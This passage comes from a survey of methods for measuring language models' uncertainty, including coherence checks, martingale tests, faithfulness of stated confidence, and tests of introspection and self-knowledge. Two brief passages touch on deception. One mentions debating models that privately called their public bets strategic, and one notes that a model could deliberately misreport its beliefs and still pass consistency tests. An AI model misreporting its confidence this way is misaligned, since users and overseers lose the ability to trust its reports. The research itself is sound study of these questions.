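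Paplhám and colleagues found that choosing images to label by the model's true regret beat random choice for the faces. On the DCIC images, choosing by true regret usually did about as well as random choice or worse. The median change in their measure of accuracy, relative to random choice, was −0.2% for networks trained on all the labels and −4.0% for those trained on one label per image. Standard scores, such as the entropy of the prediction, generally did better. Active learning is therefore a poor test of regret estimates, because even a perfect estimate could fail it.

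It is debatable whether these labels show the true uncertainty. Each photograph in CIFAR-10H shows one object, so for someone who wants to know what it is, all the uncertainty is epistemic. The annotators' disagreement measures how people respond to a small, blurry picture. Likewise, each person in APPA-REAL has one real age, and the guesses measure how old that person looks. As with the doctors' readings of X-rays, these labels are the right reference only for a model that predicts what people will say.

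Fifty labels also give only an estimate of how people in general would respond. If 90% of people would call an image a cat, the share among 50 annotators has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The measured regret of a model that gave a probability of exactly 90% would therefore usually be above zero.

### Questions with several valid answers

The tasks so far have a fixed list of possible answers or a single number to predict. Wizgall and colleagues' datasets have at most 21 input columns, and they trained their methods on fewer than 5,000 examples. An open question to a language model has no fixed list of possible answers, and nobody knows the prior that the world's facts came from.

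Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, built a reference for questions with several valid answers. They define epistemic uncertainty as the regret under the logarithmic score. If p\*(y) is the true probability of answer y and p(y) is the model's, this is

Σ p\*(y) log(p\*(y) / p(y)).

If only one answer is right, the sum reduces to −log p(right answer). If the model's most likely answer has a probability of 40%, the right answer has at most 40%, so the model's epistemic uncertainty is at least 0.92. Varied answers therefore always show that the model is missing knowledge, but consistent answers are good evidence of knowledge only if the model is rarely both confident and wrong.

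This link doesn't hold when several answers are valid. Suppose a model assigns 50% probability to each of two answers. Its epistemic uncertainty is 0 if both are equally valid, but log 2, or about 0.69, if only one is right. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only those probabilities can distinguish the cases. Ensemble disagreement has a similar problem. Two models that each assign 100% probability to a different answer disagree as much as possible, but their average is exactly right if both answers are equally valid.

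To test this, Tomov and colleagues took questions from two existing collections, AmbigQA and *MAQA*, which Yang, Yoo and Lee built to study questions with several answers. They counted how often English Wikipedia stated each valid answer, using a language model to check that the passage supported it. For a question asking for one princess in the film *Frozen*, they found 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna, so they set the true probabilities at 67% and 33%. They obtained such probabilities for 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA.

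The study applied seven estimators to six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The score is the probability that, of two questions, the one with the higher estimate also has the higher epistemic uncertainty, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Questions | Range of scores | Semantic entropy, Gemma 3 12B base model |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (one right answer) | 0.65–0.91 | 0.91 |
| MAQA (several) | 0.49–0.65 | 0.55 |
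| AmbigQA (several) | 0.56–0.67 | 0.66 |

On the most ambiguous questions, many estimators did worse than chance. A model that matches the reference on these questions should give varied answers, so varied answers were a sign of low epistemic uncertainty. Probes that Tomov and colleagues trained on the models' activations did little better than the other estimators.

Part of this failure comes from the reference. A model that names Elsa 99% of the time always gives a valid answer, but its epistemic uncertainty by this definition is about 0.9, because it mentions Anna less often than Wikipedia does. Tomov and colleagues argue that an ideal model with unlimited training data would match the frequencies in its training text, though they acknowledge that nobody has shown language models approach this. They found similar frequencies in two other large collections of text, which suggests the counts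 are reliable but doesn't show that a good answerer should reproduce them.

*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by accepting any valid answer. It uses 539 sets of three related questions, written with the help of GPT-5 and checked by people. In each set, one question has a single right answer, one has several ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one lacks necessary information ("When was that building constructed?"). The correct response to the last kind is to ask for clarification.

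The three models, again with 8 to 14 billion parameters, rarely asked for clarification. They picked an interpretation and answered with apparent confidence. Every kind of estimator correlated with correctness most strongly on the single-answer questions, so the weakness on ambiguous questions doesn't depend on using Wikipedia's frequencies as the truth.

No kind of estimator was best on every type of question. Methods that combined token probabilities with agreement between samples did best on single-answer questions, while token-based methods could do better when several answers were valid. Stated confidence did well when some of the questions were unclear, especially in the largest model. The models nearly always answered unclear questions directly, which counted as wrong, so success on this mixed set depended largely on recognising unclear questions rather than on knowing the answers.

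Recognising ambiguity and recognising ignorance seem to be different skills. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models (2026)* trained probes to recognise ambiguous questions, then used them to judge a model's confidence in its answers. These probes did better than an ordinary probe in 8 of 12 settings, but often did much worse in the other 4. Probes trained on ignorance that the researchers had deliberately induced in the model did better than the ordinary probe in 11 of 12.

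### Exact probabilities for written cases

Researchers can also write the text themselves, so they know the exact probability of each outcome. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses simple invented worlds in which hidden factors determine an outcome, such as whether a company defaults on its debt or a journal-style review accepts a paper. A model reads a memo that reveals only some of the factors.

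In the credit world, a company defaults if its resources plus a random adjustment are less than its obligations. The adjustment is 0 with probability 76%, −1 or 1 with probability 9% each, and −3 or 3 with probability 3% each. If the memo shows that resources exactly equal obligations, the company defaults whenever the adjustment is negative, so the true probability is 12%. If the memo omits a factor, the researchers average the default probability over that factor's possible values. Each visible fact has its own fixed phrase, so the wording reveals those facts and nothing else.

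Dai and colleagues gave 16 models 25 example memos with their outcomes and asked them for probabilities in new cases. They scored each answer by its regret under the logarithmic score. GPT-5.6 Terra did best on peer review and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on credit risk.

More examples didn't always help. On peer review, going from no examples to 50 lowered the average regret of Jev, a model designed to output probabilities, from 0.248 to 0.203, but raised that of GPT-5.6 Luna from 0.199 to 0.411. For comparison, a model that gives a probability of 62% when the true probability is 90% has a regret of about 0.20, and one that gives 47% has a regret of about 0.41.

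When the true probabilities are known, researchers can also find faults in the tests. Dai and colleagues measured calibration separately in dozens of groups of cases and took the largest weighted gap as the error. Even the true probabilities had a measured error above zero at every sample size, because chance always produces a gap in some group. They also tested the method that uses several labels per input to check second-order distributions. With few labels, a predictor could match the label frequencies well and still be far from the distribution of true probabilities, though the difference shrank as the number of labels grew.

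In another controlled test, *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities (2026)* used 520 written scenarios with known posterior probabilities. After calibration, two language models' output probabilities were close to the known posteriors for new scenarios. The average error was about 0.04 on the Jensen–Shannon measure, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The calibration relied on scenarios of the same kind with known answers.

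Dai and colleagues' memos use fixed templates and have only two possible outcomes, and the models have to learn the rules of an invented world from the examples. The memos therefore test how well a model can infer probabilities from a small amount of evidence. Asking for the painter's birth year instead tests whether a model can tell how reliable its memory of its training text is. No one can write down the process that produced that text and its errors.

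## Can stated uncertainty be checked without an answer key?

Nobody can look up the right probability that the painter was born in 1961, but some combinations of probabilities must be wrong. If a model gives 90% to "born in 1961" and 80% to "born in the 1960s", at least one of those percentages is wrong, because anyone born in 1961 was born in the 1960s. A researcher can find such mistakes without knowing anything about the painter.

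### Selling a system a sure loss

Suppose a system assigns a probability of 70% to an event and 50% to its negation. If it bets at these probabilities, it will pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the event happens, and 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't.

| The system's gain or loss | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on the event, bought for 70 cents | +30 cents | −70 cents |
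| Ticket on the negation, bought for 50 cents | −50 cents | +50 cents |
| Total | −20 cents | −20 cents |

The system has paid $1.20 for a pair of tickets that is always worth $1. Philosophers use the term "Dutch book" for a set of bets that guarantees a loss. If the two percentages had added up to less than 100%, the opponent would have bought both tickets from the system instead.

De Finetti proved that a Dutch book exists exactly when no probability distribution fits all the stated numbers. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that, as a result, if no Dutch book exists against a set of answers, no other test can show them to be incoherent.

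Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence by the largest profit an opponent can guarantee per dollar of stakes:

profit = max over stakes b of [min over outcomes of Σ bᵢ(eᵢ − pᵢ)], with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, eᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, and a negative stake is a bet against the event. In the example, the opponent gains 20 cents on two one-dollar tickets, so the profit is 0.10 per dollar staked. This profit also measures how far the probabilities are from being coherent. The nearest coherent pair is 60% and 40%, which is 10 percentage points from each stated probability. Nobody has to place the bets, so the measure works even for a system that would refuse to gamble.

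### Consistency checks for AI forecasters

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) presents a way to find mistakes in systems whose answers people can't grade, such as chess programs that play far better than people. Rotating or mirroring a chessboard doesn't change who is winning if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. But in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, Leela Chess Zero's evaluation changed by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

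They also tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on questions about future events. The probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 100%, but the total was off by more than 20 points in 53% of pairs for GPT-3.5 and 11% for GPT-4. GPT-4 did much worse on Bayes' rule, which requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A). The two sides differed by more than 4 points in 59% of cases. Randomness explained only a small part of the inconsistency, since repeating identical questions produced less than a fifth as many large discrepancies as rewording them.

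*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) puts ten such checks on a common scale. Its arbitrage score is the profit an opponent could guarantee in a market with logarithmic payoffs. For an event and its negation, probabilities of 50% and 60% give a score of 0.010, while 89% and 1% give 0.057. Each pair's sum is 10 points away from 100%, but the logarithmic score penalizes errors near 0% or 100% more.

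They then compared consistency with accuracy on questions that had since been resolved. The check that best tracked accuracy required P(A) × P(B given A) to equal P(A and B). Forecasters that violated it more tended to have worse Brier scores, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 on two sets of questions. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. The average of all ten arbitrage scores had correlations of 0.62 and 0.49 with Brier scores, only slightly higher than the 0.55 and 0.38 for errors on the MMLU exam. Much of the link may therefore exist because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

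In a 2026 study of newer models, Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models the recent returns of a stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. They asked each question in a separate conversation. In one case, a model gave 40.0% and 38.3% to two neighbouring ranges but 81.7% to the combined range.

Average profits ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making Mistral's answers coherent would therefore require changing at least one probability by about 20 percentage points on average. GPT-OSS-120B, from August 2025, was more coherent than newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models' rankings by coherence and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. However, the Brier scores were close together, and the outcomes may have been in some models' training data.

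Irrelevant remarks could make GPT-OSS-120B's answers much less coherent. Incoherence rose when the user mentioned having had coffee, and most when the user expressed optimism or a gut feeling of around 70%. If such a remark pulls the probabilities of both an event and its negation towards 70%, they will add up to more than 100%. When the researchers asked all 14 questions in one message, the incoherence almost disappeared. The model may simply have made the numbers add up when it gave them together.

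### Today's probability and tomorrow's

Probabilities should also be consistent over time, meaning that today's forecast should always equal the expected value of tomorrow's. Statisticians call a sequence of forecasts with this property a martingale. Suppose a model gives 70% to 1961 and is about to read a letter by the painter. It gives a 60% chance that the letter will raise its probability to 90%, and a 40% chance that the letter will lower it to 40%. The average is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%, which matches its current forecast. If an unfavourable letter would lower the probability only to 60%, the average would be 78%, and the model should already give 78%.

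In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) showed models a series of random outcomes, such as 50 tosses of a biased coin, and had them continue it. Tosses that a model invents contain no new information about the coin, so its forecast shouldn't drift on average as it adds more. Most models passed this test when they added 25 tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were more common with 100. In a test with numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed.

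If a model passes the martingale test, its continuations can reveal more than a single percentage does. In the earlier example, Alice knows that every coin in a bag is fair, and Bob thinks each has two heads or two tails. Both start with a 50% forecast for heads. If they imagine many tosses of one coin, Alice will write a mixture and stay at 50%, while Bob will write only heads or only tails and move to 100% or 0%. Both pass the test, because Bob's two possible forecasts average 50%. The spread of each person's later forecasts gives their second-order distribution without anyone tossing a coin, but it doesn't show whether their beliefs about the bag are correct.

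In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They asked a model the same question many times in one conversation, where it could see its earlier answers. Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Training the model to match its early probabilities to its later ones greatly reduced the drift. The training lowered the expected calibration error in four of six comparisons and raised it in the other two.

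*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) looked for predictable changes of mind during reasoning. A second language model read each step and rated how strongly the text favoured a claim. In 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and type of question, claims with a higher rating tended to gain more support at the next step. For DeepSeek V3 on controversial opinions, a claim that started 10 points higher rose by about 1.2 points more per step.

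He and colleagues interpret this as models entrenching their existing views. But the pattern could also come from early ratings that are too cautious rather than later ones that are too extreme, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations. In forecasting, the combinations that strayed further from a martingale had worse Brier scores, which is some evidence for entrenchment. He and colleagues didn't find this link when models judged academic papers.

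### Reading uncertainty from choices

Researchers can also look at how much a system bets, whether it pays for information, or whether it declines to answer a question. But each choice depends on the system's goals as well as its beliefs.

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) treats the size of a model's stake in an even-odds bet as a signal of its confidence. A system that maximises its expected wealth should stake everything whether its confidence is 51% or 99%. A system that maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth should stake a fraction 2p − 1 of its money, where p is its confidence, which is 20% at 60% confidence and 80% at 90%. The stake therefore reveals confidence only if the researcher knows how the system values money. A system can also choose its bet for reasons other than confidence. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) describes models that placed public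 bets on their own victory and wrote in their private reasoning that the bets were strategic.

A system's decision to seek more information is no easier to interpret. In the archive search example, running the search implies a chance of error above 20% because a wrong answer is five times as bad as the search. If it were twenty times as bad, the threshold would be only 5%. Skipping the search doesn't show certainty either. As *Contrarian Incentives and Costly Social Learning* (2025) explains, information is valuable only if it might change the decision. Suppose a doctor treats anyone whose chance of having a disease is above 20%. A patient's chance is 70%, and a test would change it to 90% or 40%. The doctor would treat the patient either way and so has no reason to order the test, despite being far from certain. Declining to answer is just as ambiguous, since the system may consider mistakes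 very serious.

With enough choices, a researcher can sometimes test beliefs and goals together. Andrews describes a test in which a system divides its money between claims that each pay out in a different situation. Suppose a claim on rain costs 60 cents, a claim on no rain costs 40 cents, and the system buys more of the rain claim. If extra money is worth less to the system the more it has, and is worth the same in either weather, its probability of rain must be at least 60%. If the prices change to 30 and 70 cents and it buys more of the no-rain claim, its probability of rain must be at most 30%, so no single belief explains both choices. These limits no longer follow if money could be worth more to the system in the rain, just as it was worth more to the farmer in a drought.

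Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, used weaker assumptions to compare models' stated probabilities with their decisions. They asked models for the probability that a patient was ill and, in a separate conversation, whether to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. They assumed that the value of each action to the model depends only on whether the patient is ill. Without this assumption, some set of goals could explain any pattern of decisions.

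One test needs no answer key. As a model's stated probability of illness rises, its choices should shift towards actions that are better if the patient is ill. Fifteen of the 16 combinations of model and medical task were consistent with this, and one clearly was not.

Yamin and colleagues' other test does use the true diagnoses. Among patients to whom a model gives the same probability, its decision shouldn't help predict who is ill. By their main statistical measure, it did help in all 16 combinations, so the decisions reflected information missing from the stated probabilities. Adding the decision reduced the squared error in predicting illness by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, compared with 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Noise in the stated probabilities could explain part of this, since the decision would then provide a second measurement of the same belief. They also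 acknowledge that a sophisticated model could pass both tests while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

### Coherent and wrong

An ideal reasoner would be coherent, but a coherent system can still be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. The painter model can give 90% to 1961 and 10% to all other years combined without risk of a Dutch book, even if the evidence supports 70% for 1961.

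Training or prompting a system for coherence can also make its answers consistent without correcting the underlying error. Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its negation. Large negation errors fell from 11% to 3% of pairs, but errors on reworded questions rose from 13% to 17%. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that also answered related questions and adjusted its answers to fit together. It became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but didn't reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. A system can pass several of the checks by answering 50% to every question. Training for accuracy may work better, since Andrews cites a 2025 study in which training a model on the outcomes of forecasts also made it more consistent.

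The best argument for these checks is that incoherence proves there is an error even when nobody can check the individual answers. If a system gives 70% to an event and 50% to its negation, at least one of these must be 10 or more percentage points from the real probability. Changing the forecasts to 60% and 40% lowers the sum of the two Brier penalties from 0.34 to 0.32 if the event happens, and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it doesn't. The correction is guaranteed to help, but only a little, and 60% is still a terrible forecast if the event is almost impossible.

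Andrews and Sarkar used this approach on stock returns two, five and ten years ahead, which have no answer key yet. GPT-OSS-120B's average incoherence was between 0.007 and 0.008, so the largest error in each set of answers was at least 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points on average, and could have been much larger.

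## Does a model's stated confidence report its own state?

Coherence checks compare a model's statements with each other. Researchers can also compare a statement with the model that made it. When the painter model says it is 90% sure of 1961, they can ask:

- Does the 90% match the model's sampled agreement, the share of repeated answers that agree with this one?
- Does the 90% draw on privileged access, meaning information about the model that an outside observer lacks?
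- Did an internal state of the model cause the 90%, so that a different state would have produced a different number?

A model's stated confidence can match how often its sampled answers agree without reporting the model's own state. Suppose a model gives 60% confidence for any date about an obscure painter, because its training text often mentions that such facts are hard to remember. For one painter, 60% of its sampled answers do agree. But anyone could have made the same guess, and the stated number would stay the same if the model's memory of that date became stronger or weaker.

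### Comparing words with samples

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measured faithfulness, the match between stated uncertainty and sampled agreement, in ordinary prose. They split each response into separate claims. A second language model rated how decisively the response made each claim, from 0 to 1, and 20 more samples gave the claim's sampled agreement. The faithfulness of a response with N claims is

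1 − (1/N) Σ |decisiveness − sampled agreement|.

Suppose a response calls a painter Danish without hedging and adds "probably born in 1961". If these two claims have decisiveness ratings of 1 and 0.7 and sampled agreements of 0.9 and 0.6, each rating differs from its agreement by 0.1, so the response's faithfulness is 0.9.

A plain average over responses would favour models whose sampled answers usually agree. If a model never hedges and its sampled agreement is 1 on 90 questions and 0 on the other 10, its average faithfulness is 0.9, although it sounds just as certain on the 10 where it is guessing. Liu and colleagues therefore use a score called cMFG, which groups responses by sampled agreement and gives each level equal weight. This model would score 0.5.

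They treat 0.5 as the score of a model whose decisiveness is unrelated to its confidence. That score is correct for a model that always sounds certain, because its faithfulness then equals its sampled agreement, which averages 0.5 if every level of agreement counts equally. But a model that gave every claim the same hedge, with a decisiveness of 0.5, would be off by only 0.25 on average. It would score 0.75, even though its hedges wouldn't help users identify which claims to doubt.

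Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten sets of questions. When not told to express uncertainty, the models had average scores of 0.36 to 0.54, largely because they rarely hedged. Using the best of several simple prompts for each set raised the averages to 0.50 to 0.62, still below the 0.75 for constant hedging. For 14 of the 16 models, average decisiveness did not correlate statistically significantly with average agreement among their sampled answers across datasets and prompts.

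There are two reasons to be cautious about the exact scores. The judge's ratings of decisiveness correlated with people's ratings at only 0.64 to 0.68. Some scores for individual datasets are also below 0.25, the minimum when responses cover every level of agreement, so gaps in coverage must have affected the averages.

Models might still use hedges consistently in a way that people don't expect. If a model wrote "perhaps" only when its sampled agreement was about 90%, a reader could learn what "perhaps" meant. Liu and Cohan tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. For each hedge, they averaged the sampled agreement of the sentences in which a model used it, then used that average to predict the sampled agreement of new sentences with the same hedge.

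The predictions were off by an average of 8 to 16 percentage points on new questions from the same dataset, depending on the model, and by 12 to 29 points on questions from other datasets. GPT-5's error rose from 11 to 26 points, so a reader who had learned what its hedges meant in one subject could be badly misled in another. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, at 8 and 12 points, but this was partly because its sampled agreement hardly varied from one hedge to another, so its hedges gave readers little information.

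Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order across datasets, but much of this consistency came from counting "no hedge" as one of the options. When Liu and Cohan excluded that option, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models mark the difference between hedging and not hedging more reliably than the difference between "probably" and "possibly".

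Stated percentages avoid the problem of interpreting words, but they don't match the other measures either. In the multiple-choice test by Terranova and colleagues, which covered seven languages, stated percentages had the worst calibration, below even hedging words. Some models stated confidences below 25% in their chosen answers, although the questions had only four options. This test compares confidence with correct answers, so it doesn't measure faithfulness directly. But the stated percentages can't have matched the models' sampled agreement on every question, because then the two would have had the same calibration.

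Two measures can be equally well calibrated without matching on individual questions. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.036 and sampled agreement had one of 0.043, a difference well within the margin of error. But sampled agreement had more than twice the resolution, meaning it was much better at sorting questions into groups with different success rates.

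Asking a model to state its confidence can also change the state it is supposed to report. When Terranova and colleagues gave models examples of hedged answers and asked for a hedge, the expected calibration error of the token probabilities rose from 0.11 to 0.28. A stated confidence that matched those probabilities would describe the model in that conversation, but it might not describe the same model answering without the request.

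### One difficulty scale for twenty models

A model's stated confidence can match its sampled agreement without any self-knowledge. The model could learn which questions are generally hard for language models and state its confidence accordingly. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, looked for knowledge specific to each model. They asked 20 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. In the main test, the models had to answer yes or no before attempting the question.

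Moran and Whiting used factor analysis to look for a few hidden scales that could explain the many answers. Suppose one model says it can answer the 80 easiest of 100 questions, another says the 50 easiest, and a third says the 30 easiest. They disagree about many questions, but a single ranking by difficulty and three cut-offs explain every answer. If each model instead judged questions by its own strengths, one ranking would explain much less.

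On SQuAD, a reading test that the researchers turned into a general-knowledge test by removing the passages, one scale explained about 55% of the variation in the models' confidence. This isn't a fault in itself, because one scale also explained about 68% of the variation in which questions they got right. But the two scales differed, with a correlation of 0.59 between the questions' positions on them, which fell to 0.23 for questions on which the models were divided in both confidence and results. The shared confidence scale therefore matched actual difficulty mainly for questions that nearly all the models got right or nearly all got wrong.

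One scale was less dominant on the other knowledge tests. On the mathematics and programming tests, the data violated the method's assumption that each yes or no comes from applying a cut-off to a bell-shaped signal, so Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

They also used a test called pairwise calibration, which needs no hidden scales. Suppose Claude says it can answer a question and Gemini says it can't. If these statements reflect each model's own abilities, Claude should do better than Gemini on such questions, and worse on questions where their statements are reversed. Kendall's tau measures this relationship on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means differences in confidence don't predict differences in performance. The average across pairs of models was 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems.

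Even these small values can arise without self-knowledge. A weak model that always answers no will usually do worse than a strong model that always answers yes, so the pair will get a positive score even though neither model's answer depends on the question. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except MATH, a set of competition problems. They conclude that a model's self-assessment is about as likely to describe another model's performance as its own.

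On MATH, the average was 0.072, but the relationship came almost entirely from pairs in which only one model had been trained to reason before answering. These reasoning models had often solved the problem before saying whether they could. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, because they wanted to measure whether a model can judge its abilities without using them. Trying the problem first is still a good method for a user who only wants an accurate confidence estimate.

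### Can another model make the same prediction?

Training models to predict success gave similar results. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama3-70B to predict from a question alone whether it would answer correctly, and trained Qwen2.5-72B to make the same predictions about Llama. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. These figures are weak evidence on their own, because Llama's accuracy on this test is about 78%, so always predicting success would have worked about as well.

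In the same study, when the predictors could also see the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models' answers, probably because it had learned more of the facts. Xiao and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on records of eight models' successes and failures. Its AUROC was 0.041 higher on average than when they trained it only on the record of the model it had to judge. The other models' records were thus a useful substitute for information from inside the model being judged.

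However, predicting correctness may be a poor test of privileged access. Whether 1961 is right depends on the painter as well as the model, so a second model that has learned the correct date can judge the answer better than the first model can. The answer the first model would give if asked again depends only on that model and its settings, so any inside information should be most useful for predicting that answer.

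According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations in *Looking Inward* (2024). The model predicted its behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, which suggests that the first model used information missing from the records. The advantage was often limited to simple tasks.

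The survey also describes a negative result from *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025). The study asked models for judgments, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and compared these with the probabilities the models assign to sentences. A model's judgments tracked its own probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities. The study tested whether a model's reports about itself have an advantage over what an outsider could find out, which is the standard in the title of another paper, *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025).

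Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found a reason some comparisons may miss privileged information. They trained some probes to predict a model's success from its own activations while it read a question, and others to predict that model's success from other models' activations. Neither kind consistently did better on full sets of questions. But any two models were both right or both wrong on 75% to 80% of the questions, so a sign that one model would succeed was usually a sign that the other would too.

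The researchers therefore tested the same probes on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own activations now had an advantage on factual questions, but still had none on mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success on factual questions depends on what each model remembers, whereas the difficulty of a mathematics problem comes from the problem itself. The factual advantage first appeared about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the networks' layers and then grew, which fits this explanation.

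The advantage was small, between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC on TriviaQA, averaged over layers. The figures imply that the three main models' own-activation probes had AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions. The test also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, because when the two models' results are opposite, detecting that the outside model will succeed counts against a probe. The gap is therefore evidence that activations contain model-specific information, but it probably exaggerates how useful that information would be in practice.

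### Games that don't ask for a confidence

A model may have information that it doesn't put into words. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided self-reports by adapting experiments on animals, some of which let the animal decline a difficult trial. In the Delegate Game, a model that has seen a teammate's results on earlier questions either answers a new question or passes it to the teammate. The goal is to maximise the team's correct answers. A model that can detect which questions it can answer should keep those and pass on the others.

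Ackerman compared these choices with whether the models had answered the same questions correctly in an ordinary test. A model could do well by passing on long or technical questions, so he calculated partial correlations, which measure the relationship left after removing the effect of features such as length and topic. Across 17 models and four question sets, the highest partial correlation between choices and correctness was 0.3. Many of the correlations were statistically significant, but few models had significant results on all four sets.

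For models that reveal token probabilities, Ackerman also compared the choices with how evenly the probabilities were spread across the answer options. This is a fairer test of self-monitoring, because a model can track its own confidence perfectly even if that confidence is a poor predictor of whether its answers are correct. The highest partial correlation was nearly 0.5. Newer models generally did better on both measures, though the newest in the study date from August 2025.

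Some models rarely delegated, even to a teammate that had answered every earlier question correctly. Their choices therefore understate what they could detect about their own knowledge, just as a shy person's confidence ratings can.

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answers. The researcher tells the model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong and asks for a different one, without showing it what it said. If the painter model had answered 1961, it would have to work out that it had probably said 1961 and then choose another year. As a control, Ackerman told the model that its response had been lost and asked it to choose again. He measured success by how much more often the model changed its answer in the game than in the control. Recent models had some success, and none of the alternative strategies Ackerman tested could explain the GPT models'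 results. Models that did well in one game didn't reliably do well in the other, so recognising that one knows an answer may be a different skill from predicting what one will say.

### Why the results differ

The results look contradictory, but the studies gave models different ways to reveal self-knowledge and compared them with different outsiders.

| Study | Source of the prediction | Comparison | Evidence of self-knowledge |
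|---|---|---|---|
| Moran and Whiting | One yes or no per question | Other models' answers and results | Almost none |
| Xiao and colleagues | Trained predictions of correctness | Another model with the same training | Almost none |
| Ashuach and colleagues | Activations | Other models' activations | Slight for facts, none for mathematics |
| Ackerman | Choices in games | Visible features of the question, or a control prompt | Weak, but stronger in newer models |
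| Binder and colleagues | Trained predictions of behaviour | Another model trained on that behaviour | Clear in simple tasks |

Ackerman's comparison is less demanding than Moran and Whiting's. A question can be hard for reasons other than its length and topic, and a second model might detect those reasons. A model that relied only on accurate estimates of what is difficult for language models in general could therefore do well in the Delegate Game but fail the pairwise test. Both results could be right if models mostly use information about difficulty that they share, and have little that is specific to themselves.

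One yes or no per question is also a coarse measure. Moran and Whiting set the temperature to 0, so a model gives the same answer whether its internal probability of "yes" is 51% or 99%. If Claude is 95% confident of "yes" on a question and Gemini is 70% confident, both answer yes, and the pairwise test can't detect the difference, even if it reflects a real difference in what the models know. The test shows that these brief answers contain little information specific to each model, but the models' internal states could contain more.

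Moran and Whiting partly addressed this by asking one or two models per benchmark the same yes-or-no question 20 times and using the share of yes answers as a finer measure. In six of seven comparisons, the average of all the models' single answers predicted the chosen model's success better than that share did, and in the other the two predicted it about equally well. This doesn't rule out individual knowledge, because averaging many models removes noise and includes models that know more than the one being judged.

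They also trained a simple classifier on the text that a model wrote while deciding whether it could answer, using features such as the number of words like "maybe" and "wait". On three of the six benchmarks, the classifier predicted success better than the model's 20 answers did. On legal questions, for example, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.47 for Gemini Flash's answers. A model's final statement can therefore leave out useful information from its reasoning.

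### Setting the state by hand

All these studies have to infer the model's internal state from indirect evidence, such as its answers in another test. If the model's stated confidence doesn't match the inferred state, the statement may be wrong or the researcher may have misjudged the state. If they do match, the difficulty of the question may have influenced both. Changing the state directly avoids both problems, because the researcher knows what changed and can keep the question the same.

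Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used concept injection to test whether several of Anthropic's Claude models could notice a thought added to their activations. To find the pattern for capital letters, for instance, he recorded a model's activations on text in capitals and subtracted its activations on a control text. In an unrelated conversation, he then told the model he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed one. Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting.

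Lindsey requires a report to meet four conditions before it counts as introspective awareness:

- It must be accurate.
- It must depend causally on the state it describes. A model that correctly calls itself a neural network because developers trained it to do so fails this condition.
- The influence must be internal. A model that notices its own odd sentences and infers that something is wrong has only read its output.
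- The model must represent the fact that it is in the state. If an injected pattern for "love" simply makes the word "love" more likely, the model may complete the sentence "I am thinking about" correctly without having noticed anything.

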